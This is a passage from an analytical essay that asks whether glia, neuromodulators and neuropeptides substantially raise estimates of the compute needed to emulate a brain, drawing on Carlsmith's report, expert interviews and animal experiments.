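Energy sets an upper limit, but a high one. Cells power most of their work with a molecule called ATP, and Carlsmith estimates that the brain's supply is at most about 10²⁰ molecules per second. Non-neuronal cells would get about 3 × 10¹⁸ per second if they used 3% as much as neurons. If every necessary FLOP used at least one ATP, as Carlsmith expects, glia could still account for up to 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, or 30 times the top of his range. Glia almost certainly don't use all their energy for computation, but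 the energy figures don't rule out a large total.

### What the experts told Carlsmith

Three of the experts Carlsmith interviewed commented on glia. They all expected glia to make little difference to the estimate, for different reasons.

According to Open Philanthropy's notes, Zador thinks glia are very important for understanding disease but unlikely to be important for computing. He compares glia to the bolts in a car. Someone repairing the car needs a bolt with exactly the right thread, but someone building a new car from the same template can ignore the thread and copy the engine and wheels. He therefore expects a model of the brain to work without glia.

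Marblestone disagrees about their role. In Open Philanthropy's notes, he says that glia clearly compute, and mentions a zebrafish study in which glia accumulated evidence that then drove the fish's behaviour. But he doesn't see evidence that including glia would change an estimate by orders of magnitude. The zebrafish example fits this view, because a running total can be essential to behaviour and still take only one addition per event.

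Kording, a neuroscientist at the University of Pennsylvania, is the only one of the three to give a number. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Konrad Kording, September 11, 2019*, he says glia would double the compute needed, but that estimates are probably wrong by so many orders of magnitude that this won't matter. His estimates range from 10¹⁵ operations per second, if neurons are very simple, to 10²⁰, if each is more like a small neural network that trains itself.

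Kording's factor of two is similar to Carlsmith's, but it doubles a base of 10²⁰ operations per second, so glia alone take 10²⁰, or 1,000 times the top of Carlsmith's range. Experts can agree that glia multiply the total by a small factor and still disagree enormously about how much computation glia need.

### How much the reviews depend on each other

Agreement among reviews is less convincing if they share evidence. AI Impacts quotes Sandberg and Bostrom on the slowness of glia. Carlsmith quotes them on the active role of glia, and credits AI Impacts with the argument that neurons are more central to signaling than glia because they use a large share of the energy. Carlsmith's project also grew out of arguments suggested by an advisor, Amodei, and its footnotes credit Amodei with the point about slow receptors and the argument from cell counts.

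The reviews drew on some independent evidence: Newman and Zahs measured their own waves, anatomists made the modern cell counts, and Carlsmith consulted experts. But none of the researchers or reviewers calculated how much computation it would take to include glia or neuromodulators in a model that performs a task. Each added a reason to expect a small amount, and later reviews adopted that expectation from earlier ones.

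Carlsmith says his verdict is "primarily grounded" in his sense that computational neuroscientists treat fast signaling between neurons, and changes in its strength, as the main way the brain processes information. He was inclined to defer to this view because it seemed compatible with what he found when he looked at speed, precision and other factors. He adds that the view might come mainly from outdated assumptions or the limits of experiments.

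Carlsmith's treatment of electrical synapses shows how much his conclusions depend on deferring to experts. These synapses are fast and connect two specific cells, so he can't discount them for being slow or imprecise. One expert suggested that a model might have to update them at every time step. With steps of one millisecond and one spike per second at ordinary synapses, electrical synapses would need as many updates as the ordinary ones even if they were 1,000 times rarer. Carlsmith still concludes that they probably don't add much, mainly because experts treat their role as minor.

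Carlsmith says the experts who described the field's general attitude to these mechanisms did so in comments that aren't publicly documented, so readers can't easily check what the field thinks. He also leaves out experts who remain agnostic, and there may be many of them. Zador expects many neuroscientists to say "we just don't know" how much compute the brain's tasks require, and says people's views depend heavily on their research background. Kording says people often adopt a position without much evidence if it makes their own research more important.

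Neuroscientists have also been wrong about glia before. For decades they commonly overestimated their number, citing a ratio of ten glia to every neuron until careful counting refuted it. They also underestimated what glia do by assuming that astrocytes couldn't signal locally. Marblestone points out that many of neuroscience's concepts come from what its instruments can measure, and for most of the field's history electrodes have made fast voltage changes much easier to measure than chemical ones.

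Deferring to specialists is still reasonable for someone who can't run the experiments, but it gives a best guess with no firm upper limit. Carlsmith treats it that way too, and names neuromodulation and glia as prominent possible reasons why the whole estimate might be too low. He also suspects that experts lean towards simplicity in general. If they are wrong about glia, they may be wrong about dendrites and learning for the same reason, and the errors would add up.

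### A factor of two in a range of 10,000

A doubling looks small compared with Carlsmith's uncertainty. His range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s spans four factors of ten, and a factor of two covers about 7.5% of that range on a logarithmic scale. The number of synapses alone is uncertain by a factor of ten, or 25% of the range.

His appendix makes it possible to see the effect on his probabilities. For a model with a unit for every neuron and a connection for every synapse, he gives these rough chances for the minimum compute:

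| FLOP/s | Probability |
|---|---|
| Below 10¹³ | 15% |
| 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ | 30% |
| 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷ | 30% |
| 10¹⁷ to 10²¹ | 20% |
| Above 10²¹ | 5% |

If the probability within each row is spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, doubling every possible value to account for glia would raise the chance of needing more than 10¹⁷ FLOP/s from 25% to about 29.5%. A hundredfold increase would raise it to 55%. Carlsmith's conclusion therefore holds whether glia add 10% or 100%, but it relies on his confidence that slow signals don't add a factor of 100. He partly allows for this, since one of his reasons for taking the range above 10¹⁷ seriously is the compute generally needed to model biology and chemistry in detail.

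These figures matter to forecasters because they affect the predicted dates. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated when a million dollars would buy enough computing power to emulate a brain at each level of detail. Their dates imply that each doubling of the required computing power adds about one year if supercomputer trends continue, or two years on the slower trend for ordinary computers. Going from electrical activity to the metabolome moves the date from 2033 to 2044 on the supercomputer trend, and from 2068 to 2087 on the slower one. Increasing the requirement by a small factor to include slow signals would therefore hardly change the forecast, but updating the chemistry at full speed would delay it by a decade or two.

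Cotra's 2020 draft report on biological anchors used Carlsmith's work to estimate when AI might transform the world. Cotra assumed that a transformative system would need around 10¹⁶ FLOP/s to run, ten times Carlsmith's central figure, with a wide spread on either side. The main step was then to estimate the compute needed to train such a system. Larger models need more training data, so doubling the running compute would multiply the training compute by roughly 3.5. That factor is still small compared with the range of another input, the length of time a system must act before it learns how well it did, which Cotra varied from one second to about 30 years.

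The forecast therefore included slow signals in an estimate that already had a large margin of error. In 2022 Cotra moved the median date from about 2050 to about 2040 for reasons related to AI and its economic effects, not the brain's chemistry.

Some later writers have argued for lower figures. *Thoughts on hardware compute requirements for AGI* puts the number of spikes through synapses at 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ per second, the lower half of Carlsmith's range, and calls 10¹⁴ FLOP/s a very conservative upper bound for human-level AI. A single RTX 4090, a gaming graphics card, can perform close to that. A commenter objected that the card reaches such speeds only when multiplying large, dense matrices, whereas spikes are sparse.

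The dispute was about neurons and chips, but a lower baseline for spikes also makes slow signals harder to dismiss as a small addition. If spikes took only 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, updating a single slow variable at each synapse once per second, with one FLOP per update, would at least double the total.

### What brain modelers say now

Researchers who try to simulate brains still have not settled the question. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025), a review of the field 17 years after Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap, says that models still largely omit neuromodulation and that the functional importance of glia and neuromodulators "remains poorly understood". A reply to a reader under an Asimov Press article on brain emulation says that basically no computational models of the brain simulate glia, and that data on glia is even scarcer than data on neurons.

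Carlsmith deferred to neuroscientists partly because they treat slow signals as secondary, and modelers still leave these signals out. But Zanichelli and colleagues describe the omission as a shortcoming. They call neuromodulation a crucial biological mechanism and explain that recording neuromodulators and neuropeptides across a whole brain is even harder than recording spikes. Modelers may be leaving out slow signals because they lack the data, in which case the omission is weak evidence about how much computation the signals need.

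The largest simulations have approached the scale of the human brain, though with simplified neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues say that the main hardware bottlenecks in simulating mammalian-size brains are memory and the speed of the links between processors, not arithmetic. If that also holds for slow signals, storing and moving their extra variables could be a bigger problem than supplying the FLOP/s needed to update them.

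Zanichelli and colleagues recommend starting with the roundworm, the larval zebrafish and the fruit fly, and collecting detailed data on activity, wiring and molecules from the same individual animals. Modelers could then test which biological details a faithful copy needs. They could also test the reviews' claim directly by adding glia or neuromodulators to the model, checking whether it behaves more like the animal, and counting the extra operations.

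## Whether the signals are as slow and diffuse as assumed

The argument that the brain's slow and broadcast signals need little computation assumes that they change slowly, reach many cells with the same message, or occur rarely. Many experiments test only whether these signals matter to an animal, but estimating the number of operations also requires measuring their speed and reach. So far, the astrocyte signals with the clearest effects on behaviour are slow and widespread. Researchers have also found faster, more local astrocyte signals but haven't shown that any behaviour depends on them.

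### Astrocytes that make a fish give up

The zebrafish study that Marblestone mentioned to Open Philanthropy is *Glia Accumulate Evidence that Actions Are Futile and Suppress Unsuccessful Behavior*, by Mu, Bennett and colleagues (2019). Larval zebrafish swim against a current to stay in place. The researchers held each fish still and showed it moving stripes that looked like a current. At first, the stripes shifted whenever the fish tried to swim, as if it had moved forward. Then the researchers switched this feedback off, so swimming had no effect on the stripes. The fish swam harder for a while, then stopped for tens of seconds.

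During the failed attempts, neurons that release norepinephrine fired, and calcium built up in radial astrocytes, the fish equivalent of astrocytes. When the calcium reached a threshold, the fish gave up. Quanta Magazine's *Once Thought To Support Neurons, Astrocytes Turn Out To Be in Charge* reports that fish kept swimming after the researchers disabled these cells with a laser, and stopped right away when the researchers activated them.

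It remained unclear how the astrocytes made neurons stop the swimming. In *Norepinephrine changes behavioral state through astroglial purinergic signaling*, Chen, Duque and colleagues (2025) traced the signal using fluorescent sensors in living fish. When calcium rises in the astrocytes, they release ATP, the molecule cells use for energy. Enzymes outside the cells turn the ATP into adenosine, which excites a group of hindbrain neurons that suppress swimming.

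The researchers tested several links in this chain. Giving astrocytes a protein that pumps out calcium made them release less ATP and shortened the fish's passive periods. Releasing extra ATP with a flash of ultraviolet light made fish give up sooner, though they began to struggle at the usual time. Caffeine, which blocks adenosine receptors, made them give up less without changing how often they struggled. Some imaging experiments used only four or five fish per group, and some drugs affect more than one target, but the methods all support the same pathway.

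This is strong evidence that the pathway has an important function, and it counts against Zador's comparison of glia to the bolts in a car. A model fish without this pathway would keep swimming for too long. But the pathway is slow, which suggests that modeling it needs little computation. Calcium and ATP return to normal over tens of seconds, and even direct stimulation of the norepinephrine neurons takes a few seconds to stop the swimming. *On the sidelines no more* (2025), an account by Janelia, the institute where much of the work took place, describes such signals as more than a thousand times slower than fast transmission between neurons.

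A minimal model could track the levels of norepinephrine, astrocyte calcium, ATP and adenosine. Each would rise with the one before it and gradually fade. At 10 FLOPs per update and 10 updates per second, the four levels would take 400 FLOP/s. A larval zebrafish has about 100,000 neurons, which would need 10⁷ FLOP/s even with the crudest firing rule in Carlsmith's range. The pathway would add 0.004% to that.

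That assumes one set of levels is enough for the whole fish. Chen and colleagues found that norepinephrine activates astrocytes widely and almost simultaneously, which supports the assumption, but they suggest that the effects could still differ between regions, for example because some might have more adenosine receptors than others. A model could handle this by storing a fixed number for each region, which it would not need to recalculate. They also suggest that local neuronal activity might change how sensitive each astrocyte is to norepinephrine. If so, the model would need a changing variable for each astrocyte.

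*A neuron-glia circuit anticipates hypoxia to regulate organismal oxygen use* (2026) describes another zebrafish experiment in which norepinephrine has similarly broad effects. Low oxygen changed activity across the brain. After the researchers destroyed the same group of norepinephrine neurons with a laser, low oxygen had almost no effect on the faster activity of neurons and astrocytes, and much less effect on how often the fish swam. The result makes these neurons look more important but suggests only a single brain-wide signal.

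### Norepinephrine in mice and flies

*Science* published the zebrafish study alongside experiments in mice and fruit flies. The mouse experiments had first appeared in a preprint by Lefton, Wu and colleagues (2024), *Norepinephrine Signals Through Astrocytes To Modulate Synapses*. Norepinephrine still weakened synapses when the neurons had no receptors for it, although neuroscientists had long assumed that it acted through those receptors. It stopped affecting the synapses when the researchers instead deleted the receptors from astrocytes, or silenced the astrocytes in any of three ways. As in the fish, the astrocytes signaled to neurons through adenosine made from ATP.

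Astrocytes clearly matter more than a model without them would imply, but including them may add little computation. A model that already included norepinephrine would have had it weaken synapses directly. The new result puts an astrocyte in between, so the model might need a delay and one or two more levels to track. If the astrocyte simply passes the signal on, the model could even keep the old equation with a slower response. The result would add much more computation only if each astrocyte combined norepinephrine with local information.

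Kevin Guttenplan, a researcher in Marc Freeman's laboratory, bathed dissected fruit fly brains in the fly's versions of norepinephrine. According to Quanta Magazine, astrocytes that had been ignoring the other neurotransmitters then responded to all of them. Freeman concludes that astrocytes hardly respond to synapses when an animal is calm but can respond to every synapse when it is aroused.

This kind of gating takes only one multiplication, but modeling what it controls could take much more computation. If an aroused astrocyte responds to each of its thousands of synapses separately, a model may need thousands of variables to represent it. A program could skip those calculations while the animal is calm, which would reduce the average computation but not the peak. Guttenplan's experiment shows what astrocytes can respond to when the chemical floods the whole brain, but an aroused fly may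 release it less evenly.

Astrocytes also seem to affect how synchronised the cortex is. *Norepinephrine links astrocytic activity to regulation of cortical state* reports that astrocytes in the mouse visual cortex help neurons return to synchronised firing after a burst of arousal. This signal also concerns the state of a large population, so a few variables might describe it.

### Fast calcium signals in small parts of an astrocyte

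Carlsmith's example of a fast astrocyte response, about 120 milliseconds after nearby neurons responded, comes from Stobart, Ferrari and colleagues (2018), in *Cortical Circuit Activity Evokes Rapid Astrocyte Calcium Signals on a Similar Timescale*. They moved the whiskers of awake mice while imaging calcium in neurons and astrocytes at the same time. The fast responses occurred in the astrocytes' fine branches and in the endfeet that touch blood vessels. Earlier experiments had found astrocyte responses several seconds after whisker stimulation.

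Activity at nearby synapses probably causes these signals, which don't seem to be a quick version of the norepinephrine response. *Fast signaling stars of the brain*, a ZNZ News account from a neuroscience centre in Zurich, reports that the signals continued when researchers blocked norepinephrine, serotonin and acetylcholine. They also continued in mice that lacked IP3 receptor 2, a protein that astrocytes need for their slower calcium signals.

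How often a model must update these signals depends more on how long they last than on how soon they start. In *Ca+ activity maps of astrocytes tagged by axoastrocytic AAV transfer*, Georgiou, Echeverría and colleagues (2022) recorded about 50,000 local calcium events in the same part of the cortex in awake mice. The average event lasted 1.1 seconds, and only 2.8% lasted 300 milliseconds or less. A model might therefore need about 10 updates per second to follow the shortest events reasonably well, far fewer than the 1,000 it might use for a neuron's voltage.

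Georgiou and colleagues also measured how often events happened in single astrocytes. Each recording showed 0.95 events per second while the mouse rested and 3.7 after it started running, but the microscope captured only a layer about 5 micrometres thick. *The emerging role of astrocytes in spatial cognition, action and Alzheimer's disease* gives the width of an astrocyte's territory as 100 to 120 micrometres. If the layer passed through the middle of a sphere 100 micrometres wide, the whole cell would have had roughly 13 to 50 events per second.

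If human astrocytes behaved the same way, 2 × 10¹⁰ to 4 × 10¹⁰ of them would have about 3 × 10¹¹ to 2 × 10¹² events per second. Carlsmith's baseline is 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ spikes through synapses per second, at least five times as many. At 100 FLOPs each, the astrocyte events would take at most 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, a fifth of what he thinks is probably enough for the whole brain. Human astrocytes are larger and may have more events per cell. More importantly, this estimate leaves out the computation a model would need to work out when each event starts.

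Astrocyte calcium events are small. In Georgiou and colleagues' recordings, the average event covered 6.6 square micrometres at rest and 10.8 during running. *Enhanced Primary Motor Cortex Astrocyte Calcium Signaling With Motor Learning* likewise found that most events outside the cell body covered less than 5 square micrometres. Some places within an astrocyte were repeatedly active, and these hotspots stayed in the same place for days. Georgiou and colleagues speculate that the hotspots might store memories, but their stability could also just reflect where the cell's receptors or busiest synapses are.

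### The dispute about living animals

Researchers disagree about whether sensation drives these local signals. Georgiou and colleagues cite several groups that found reliable astrocyte responses to sensory stimulation and several that did not. In their own recordings, running almost quadrupled the number of events, but touching the whiskers changed the events' frequency and size only slightly. Running raises norepinephrine and other neuromodulators throughout the brain, so most of the variation they measured could come from a broadcast signal that changes activity in thousands of small places at once.

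The computation needed to model these signals would increase most if astrocytes respond to individual spikes. Panatier, Vallée and colleagues (2011), in *Astrocytes Are Endogenous Regulators of Basal Transmission at Central Synapses*, found such responses in slices of the hippocampus, a region important for memory. Small compartments along an astrocyte's branches responded to stimulation of single synapses, and the astrocyte then strengthened ordinary transmission. If that happens throughout the living brain, a model might have to compute an astrocyte's response to every spike through a synapse.

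The response depended on a glutamate receptor called mGluR5, which is a reason to doubt that it occurs in the normal adult brain. Cheli, Angeliu and Paez (2026), in *Mechanisms and Functional Outcomes of Astrocytic Ca2+ Signaling*, explain that astrocytes make much less of this receptor after the first three weeks of life, and that it contributes very little to their calcium signals in the normal adult brain. Other receptors, mGluR2 and mGluR3, remain active in adults, but they respond mainly to bursts of spikes. A model of an astrocyte that responds only to bursts has fewer events to process, though it still has to detect the bursts.

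A calcium signal also affects task performance only if the astrocyte responds to it. Critics of gliotransmission, the release of signaling chemicals from glia to neurons, argue that it doesn't occur in a healthy brain. They say that experimenters activated astrocytes in unnaturally forceful ways, and that healthy tissue lacks both the machinery for release and the calcium waves that pass from cell to cell. If they are right about the waves, the speeds that AI Impacts used to show that glia are slow came from a process that hardly happens in a healthy brain. Savtchouk and Volterra defended the idea of gliotransmission in *Gliotransmission* (2018), citing positive results from many laboratories.

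The zebrafish experiments address part of this criticism, because the astrocytes released ATP while the fish were responding to a visual scene, without artificial stimulation. They don't settle whether astrocytes send separate messages to individual synapses, or whether every slow response begins with a broadcast. In *Network-level encoding of local neurotransmitters in cortical astrocytes*, researchers applied tiny, brief doses of the neurotransmitters GABA and glutamate in mouse tissue and living mice. A dose at one part of an astrocyte changed calcium activity in neighbouring astrocytes too, and the changes lasted for minutes.

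That result could reduce or increase the computation a model needs. If a local input soon becomes a shared level across a group of cells, a model can replace many variables with one. But the patterns differed between GABA and glutamate and may have affected how the cells responded to later inputs. If they did, a model might need to store which input arrived, and perhaps where, for several minutes. According to Cheli and colleagues, it is still unclear how astrocytes combine local signals with signals across the whole cell.

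### How many synapses share one signal

If an astrocyte does use local information, the number of variables depends on how many synapses share each calcium level. In *Astrocytes functionally integrate multiple synapses via specialized leaflet domains*, Benoit and colleagues (2025) used electron microscopy and calcium imaging to study leaflets, which are astrocyte extensions no more than 250 nanometres thick that wrap around synapses. Channels often connect neighbouring leaflets into a single compartment. Benoit and colleagues found that leaflets wrap 90% of synapses in clusters.

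The University of Geneva's *Astrocytes, the unexpected conductors of brain networks* explains how the compartments seem to work. Each time a nearby synapse is active, a little calcium enters the compartment's fluid from an internal store. One leaflet can combine signals from about ten or more neurons, and the compartment then releases a larger amount of calcium reflecting their combined activity. This is similar to the zebrafish counter, but with many more, much smaller counters.

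If each compartment serves ten synapses, a human brain with 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses would have 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ compartments, or between 250 and 5,000 for every astrocyte. Tracking one variable per compartment would take a tenth as many variables as tracking one per synapse, but far more than Carlsmith assumed when he treated each glial cell like one neuron. Adding each spike to the right compartment takes one FLOP, which would double the simplest baseline of one FLOP per spike but add only 1% to a baseline of 100 FLOPs per spike.

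*The emerging role of astrocytes in spatial cognition, action and Alzheimer's disease* reports that astrocytes lie beside about 30% of synapses in the neocortex, which makes up most of the human cortex, and 60% to 90% of dendritic spines in the hippocampus. Counting only the synapses with an astrocyte beside them would reduce the cortical figures to about a third of their size.

Astrocytes could also have smaller compartments. *Astrocyte-Mediated Plasticity* distinguishes leaflet compartments from microdomains, which handle calcium at a single synapse. The microdomains correspond to swellings 300 to 400 nanometres wide, separated by thin shafts that slow the spread of chemicals. A model that had to include each microdomain would need up to one slow variable per synapse, so the clusters would no longer save any computation.

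This anatomy shows how finely astrocytes could divide up their signals, but it doesn't establish how much of that detail a model needs. Benoit and colleagues showed that leaflet calcium reflects input from several neurons, but nobody has shown that replacing the separate signals in a cell's compartments with a single average would make an animal worse at any task.

### Dopamine and neuropeptides

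Dopamine is a good test of the broadcast assumption because people often describe it as a single signal for unexpected reward. Howe and Dombeck (2016), in *Rapid signalling in distinct dopaminergic axons during locomotion and reward*, imaged dopamine axons in the striatum of mice running on a treadmill. Some axons were active in rapid bursts when the mice moved, and largely different ones responded to unexpected rewards. These signals had sub-second precision. Stimulating the axons could make a mouse start running.

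Release sites are specialised too. In *Dopamine Secretion Is Mediated by Sparse Active Zone-like Release Sites*, Liu and colleagues (2018) used a high-resolution microscope to examine dopamine axons in the mouse striatum, and found that only about 30% of the swellings had the protein scaffold that fast synapses use to release their chemicals. Dopamine release stopped when they removed a key protein from the scaffold. In intact axons, release was fast and likely to happen when the axon fired.

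Both studies imply a higher update rate, and the first also implies more signals. But the human midbrain has roughly half a million dopamine neurons, so giving each its own signal, with 20 updates per second and 10 FLOPs per update, would take only 10⁸ FLOP/s. Applying the signals would take more computation. The human striatum has around 10⁸ neurons, and if each had 10,000 synapses that needed rescaling 10 times per second, the total would be 10¹³ FLOP/s. That is the bottom of Carlsmith's range, but only 1% of the amount he thinks is probably enough. So even fast, local dopamine signals would add little to a mid-range estimate, unless each synapse does something more complicated than rescaling.

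Neuropeptide signalling involves far more cells. *Single-cell transcriptomic evidence for dense intracortical neuropeptide networks* (Smith and colleagues, 2019) analysed which genes were active in 22,439 neurons from the mouse cortex. All or nearly all had active genes for at least one neuropeptide and at least one neuropeptide receptor. The paper matched 18 peptide genes with 29 receptor genes and found 37 pairs that could carry signals within the cortex. Gene activity shows that neurons could use these signals, but it doesn't show how often they do so or over what distance.

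The finding makes neuropeptides look more important and raises the number of variables from a handful to dozens. But the earlier illustration of a chemical map already allowed for 100 chemicals, so 37 specific pathways wouldn't change its result. If a model gave every neuron in the brain a separate response to each of the 37 pairs, it would need 3.7 × 10¹² variables, which is still far fewer than one per synapse.

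The best evidence that peptides can be fast comes from the roundworm *C. elegans*. Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, used light to activate neurons in the worm's head one at a time and recorded which others responded, testing 23,433 pairs. Experiments on mutants that can't release peptides normally showed that the results differed from predictions based on the worm's wiring diagram partly because neurons also signal outside synapses. Some of these signals took effect in less than a second, often between neurons with no direct connection.

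So a model of the worm based only on its wiring would miss signals that act quickly and affect particular neurons. *The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans* (Ripoll-Sánchez et al., 2023) mapped which neurons release each peptide and which have receptors for it, and found a dense network of possible connections. Much of the precision comes from the receptors, because a peptide can spread to every neuron nearby and still affect only those with the right receptor. A model can represent this with one shared level of the peptide and a fixed list of recipients.

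The worm's head neurons also take up less space than one of the 100-micrometre cubes in the chemical map, so a peptide can reach distant parts of its nervous system within a second or so. In a human brain, the same distance spans only a tiny patch of cortex. The worm results are good evidence for updating peptide levels several times per second, but weaker evidence for using a finer map.

### A fly brain without slow signals

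Another way to test how much slow signals matter is to leave them out and see which behaviours a model can still explain. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues did this in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (2024), using a model of the adult fruit fly's central brain built from a wiring diagram with more than 125,000 neurons and 50 million synaptic connections. Each model neuron fires when its charge reaches a threshold, and the charge gradually leaks away. The strength of a connection depends on its number of synapses, and whether it excites or inhibits depends on the neurotransmitter.

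The model has no neuropeptides, astrocytes or changing levels of neuromodulators. When the researchers activated its sugar-sensing neurons, it correctly predicted which other neurons respond to taste and which ones a fly needs to start feeding. They tested further predictions by using light to activate neurons in live flies. The model also described the circuit that makes a fly clean its antennae after something touches them.

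This is good evidence that fast signals and wiring are enough to identify the main pathways behind some reflexes. But these reflexes begin within a fraction of a second, so they are the behaviours least likely to depend on slow signals. The model also doesn't represent hunger and its connections never change, so it can't explain why a starved fly responds to sugar more strongly than a fed one, how a fly learns to avoid a smell, or what makes it fall asleep.

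Adding hunger to a simulated fly brain might take very little computation. Tsuda and colleagues trained networks that matched the sugar responses of fed and starved flies when a single factor multiplied all their connections. Simulating 125,000 neurons in one-millisecond steps, at 10 FLOPs per neuron per step, takes 1.25 × 10⁹ FLOP/s. Rescaling all 50 million connections once per second would add 4%, and changing one number per neuron instead would add 0.01%. Finding out which connections hunger changes in a real fly, and by how much, would be harder.

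### Where the evidence and the operations diverge

The findings differ greatly in how much computation they could add to a model of the human brain. The illustrative estimates below assume 4 × 10¹⁰ astrocytes and 10 updates per second for every signal, which is generous for the slower ones. Each update takes 10 FLOPs, except for peptide responses, which take 2 FLOPs per update.

| What the model adds | Separate variables | FLOP/s | Evidence of an effect on behaviour |
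|---|---|---|---|
| Four chemical levels for each astrocyte | 1.6 × 10¹¹ | 1.6 × 10¹³ | Strong in zebrafish, for a signal shared by many astrocytes |
| 37 peptide responses for each neuron | 3.7 × 10¹² | 7.4 × 10¹³ | Strong for some peptides, unknown for most of these pairs |
| One astrocyte calcium level for every ten synapses | 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ | No direct test |
| One astrocyte calcium level for each synapse | 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ | 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁷ | No direct test |

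The first two additions would together take about 9% of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, even though they give every astrocyte and neuron its own variables. The third would at least double the 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, and the last would multiply it by 11 to 101. The experiments on giving up, low oxygen and norepinephrine's effect on synapses provide no reason to go beyond the first row. The reasons to consider the last two come from anatomy and from calcium signals whose effects on behaviour nobody has isolated.

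Researchers could test those effects by blocking the local signals while leaving the response to norepinephrine intact. The mice without IP3 receptor 2 are the opposite case, since they lose much of the slow calcium signaling and keep the fast kind. If animals without the fast signals learned and behaved normally, a model could leave out the part of astrocyte signaling that takes the most computation. If the animals failed at particular tasks, researchers would still need to find out whether a model could restore performance with one calcium level per cell or would need thousands.

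## When slow processes need a lot of computation

A slow signal can still take a lot of computation to model. Slow variables need few updates when each is considered separately, but in the brain slow processes affect fast ones, depend on them, and affect each other. Modeling these connections can take more arithmetic than one would estimate from the slow signal's speed alone.

### Whether a model can freeze the slow part

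Carlsmith asked Marder whether modeling neuromodulators should require little computation because their effects take hundreds of milliseconds. According to Open Philanthropy's notes, she said it depends on how accurate the model has to be. Some modelers choose a starting state, add a neuromodulator to change it, and then calculate only the fast activity. Marder is confident that the brain doesn't work like this. Its processes take anywhere from milliseconds to hours and form many loops, and the slow ones keep changing the conditions under which the fast ones operate. A model that treats the slow processes as fixed is accurate only while the network is stationary, and Marder says that in the slower domain the network is "never really stationary".

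She also thinks the usual division into short-term, middle-term and long-term changes comes partly from scientists' methods. Experimenters have to choose a protocol that lasts two hours, two days or two weeks, but the processes they study need not match those durations. Early modelers also had too little computing power to simulate long periods in very short steps, so they were under great pressure to separate the timescales. In her view, this practical necessity became an ingrained belief.

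Her objection applies most directly to models that hold the slow variable constant. The argument from slowness only requires a model to update it less often. Mathematicians describe such a system with two equations:

- Fast part: rate of change of x = f(x, y)
- Slow part: rate of change of y = ε × g(x, y)

Here x could be a neuron's voltage and y its calcium level. The small number ε is the ratio of their speeds, so if y changes 1,000 times more slowly than x, ε is 0.001. Holding y constant works only until y has drifted noticeably. A better method, averaging, lets y keep changing but replaces g with its average over the fast activity at the current value of y. If the fast activity quickly settles into a stable pattern, the error stays roughly as small as ε, even over periods long enough for y to change completely.

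Averaging fails near a bifurcation, where a small change in y makes the fast activity jump to a different pattern. As y approaches that point, the fast activity takes longer to settle, until it is no longer fast compared with y. For a common type of jump, the error in y is around ε^(2/3). With ε at 0.001, that is 0.01, ten times the usual error. Averaging also fails when there is no gap between the timescales, because y changes appreciably before x has completed a typical stretch of activity.

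Marder's description suggests that the brain often has no such gap. But a model can avoid averaging by keeping both variables and updating y less often. Suppose a neuron has a chain of interacting processes, each ten times slower than the one before, and the fastest needs 1,000 updates per second. Together they need 1,000 + 100 + 10 + ..., or about 1,111 updates per second, so the slower processes add only 11%. If each process were twice as slow as the one before, the slower processes would double the total. A continuous range of speeds therefore adds little computation by itself, unless there are many more slow variables than fast ones.

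*Synaptic input sequence discrimination on behavioral timescales mediated by reaction-diffusion chemistry in dendrites* (Bhalla, 2017) simulated a neuron's electrical activity in steps of about 50 microseconds and its chemistry in steps of about a millisecond, with the two parts exchanging values every millisecond. The chemistry therefore needed only about a twentieth as many steps as the electrical activity, even though it could keep changing throughout the simulation.

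### A neuron that fires in bursts

Some neurons fire a burst of spikes, pause, and then fire again. In one simple explanation, each spike lets calcium into the cell, and the calcium gradually opens channels that stop the firing. The following numbers are only an illustration. The neuron starts firing when its calcium level falls to 0.4 and stops when the level reaches 0.8. In between, it continues whatever it was doing. During a burst it fires 40 times per second and each spike adds 0.03, which is an inflow of 1.2 per second. Calcium also drains away in proportion to its level:

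- While firing: rate of change of calcium = 1.2 − calcium
- While silent: rate of change of calcium = −calcium

Calcium takes 0.69 seconds to rise from 0.4 to 0.8 and another 0.69 seconds to fall back, so each burst has about 28 spikes. If a modeler freezes calcium at 0.6, the rhythm disappears and the neuron either fires forever or never fires. The two equations keep the rhythm even though they average separate spikes into a steady inflow.

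Updating calcium 100 times per second delays each switch by at most 10 milliseconds, or 1.4% of a burst. At five FLOPs per update, this takes 500 FLOP/s. Carlsmith lists 13 FLOPs per millisecond for Izhikevich's simplified model of a spiking neuron and 1,200 for the Hodgkin–Huxley model. The calcium updates would add about 4% to the computation for the simple model and 0.04% for the detailed one.

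If each spike lets in less calcium, so that the inflow is 0.82 instead of 1.2, the level only just reaches 0.8 and a burst lasts 3.0 seconds. Reducing the inflow by another 1% extends the burst to 3.6 seconds, and with a 3% reduction the burst never ends. With the original inflow, a 1% reduction would extend the burst by only 2%. So near a switching point, a precision of one part in 100 may not be enough. This supports Marder's concern about transitions, but the remedy is mostly to measure the neuron more accurately, which doesn't add operations.

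Marder's objection would add the most computation if a model had to update every slow variable as often as a fast one. With 1,000 updates per second and five FLOPs per update, one slow variable per neuron would take 5 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s across the brain, half of what Carlsmith thinks is probably enough. One per synapse would take 5 × 10¹⁷ to 5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, which is above his whole range. Marder could therefore be entirely right about slow processes that affect the whole neuron without changing the estimate much. For slow processes at synapses, the estimate depends heavily on whether a model can update their variables rarely.

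### Slow changes that depend on every spike

When an animal presses a lever and food arrives two seconds later, the synapses that helped cause the press are no longer active. To strengthen the right ones, the brain needs a record of which were recently active. In many theories, that record is an eligibility trace, a temporary mark at each synapse. A three-factor learning rule combines activity in the sending neuron, activity in the receiving neuron, and a later chemical signal such as dopamine. Open Philanthropy's notes give an example from Marblestone, in which a synapse is strengthened if both neurons were active and dopamine was present within about three seconds.

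A typical version works like this:

1. When a spike arrives at a synapse, the model checks how recently the receiving neuron fired.
2. When the receiving neuron fires, the model checks how recently each of its synapses received a spike.
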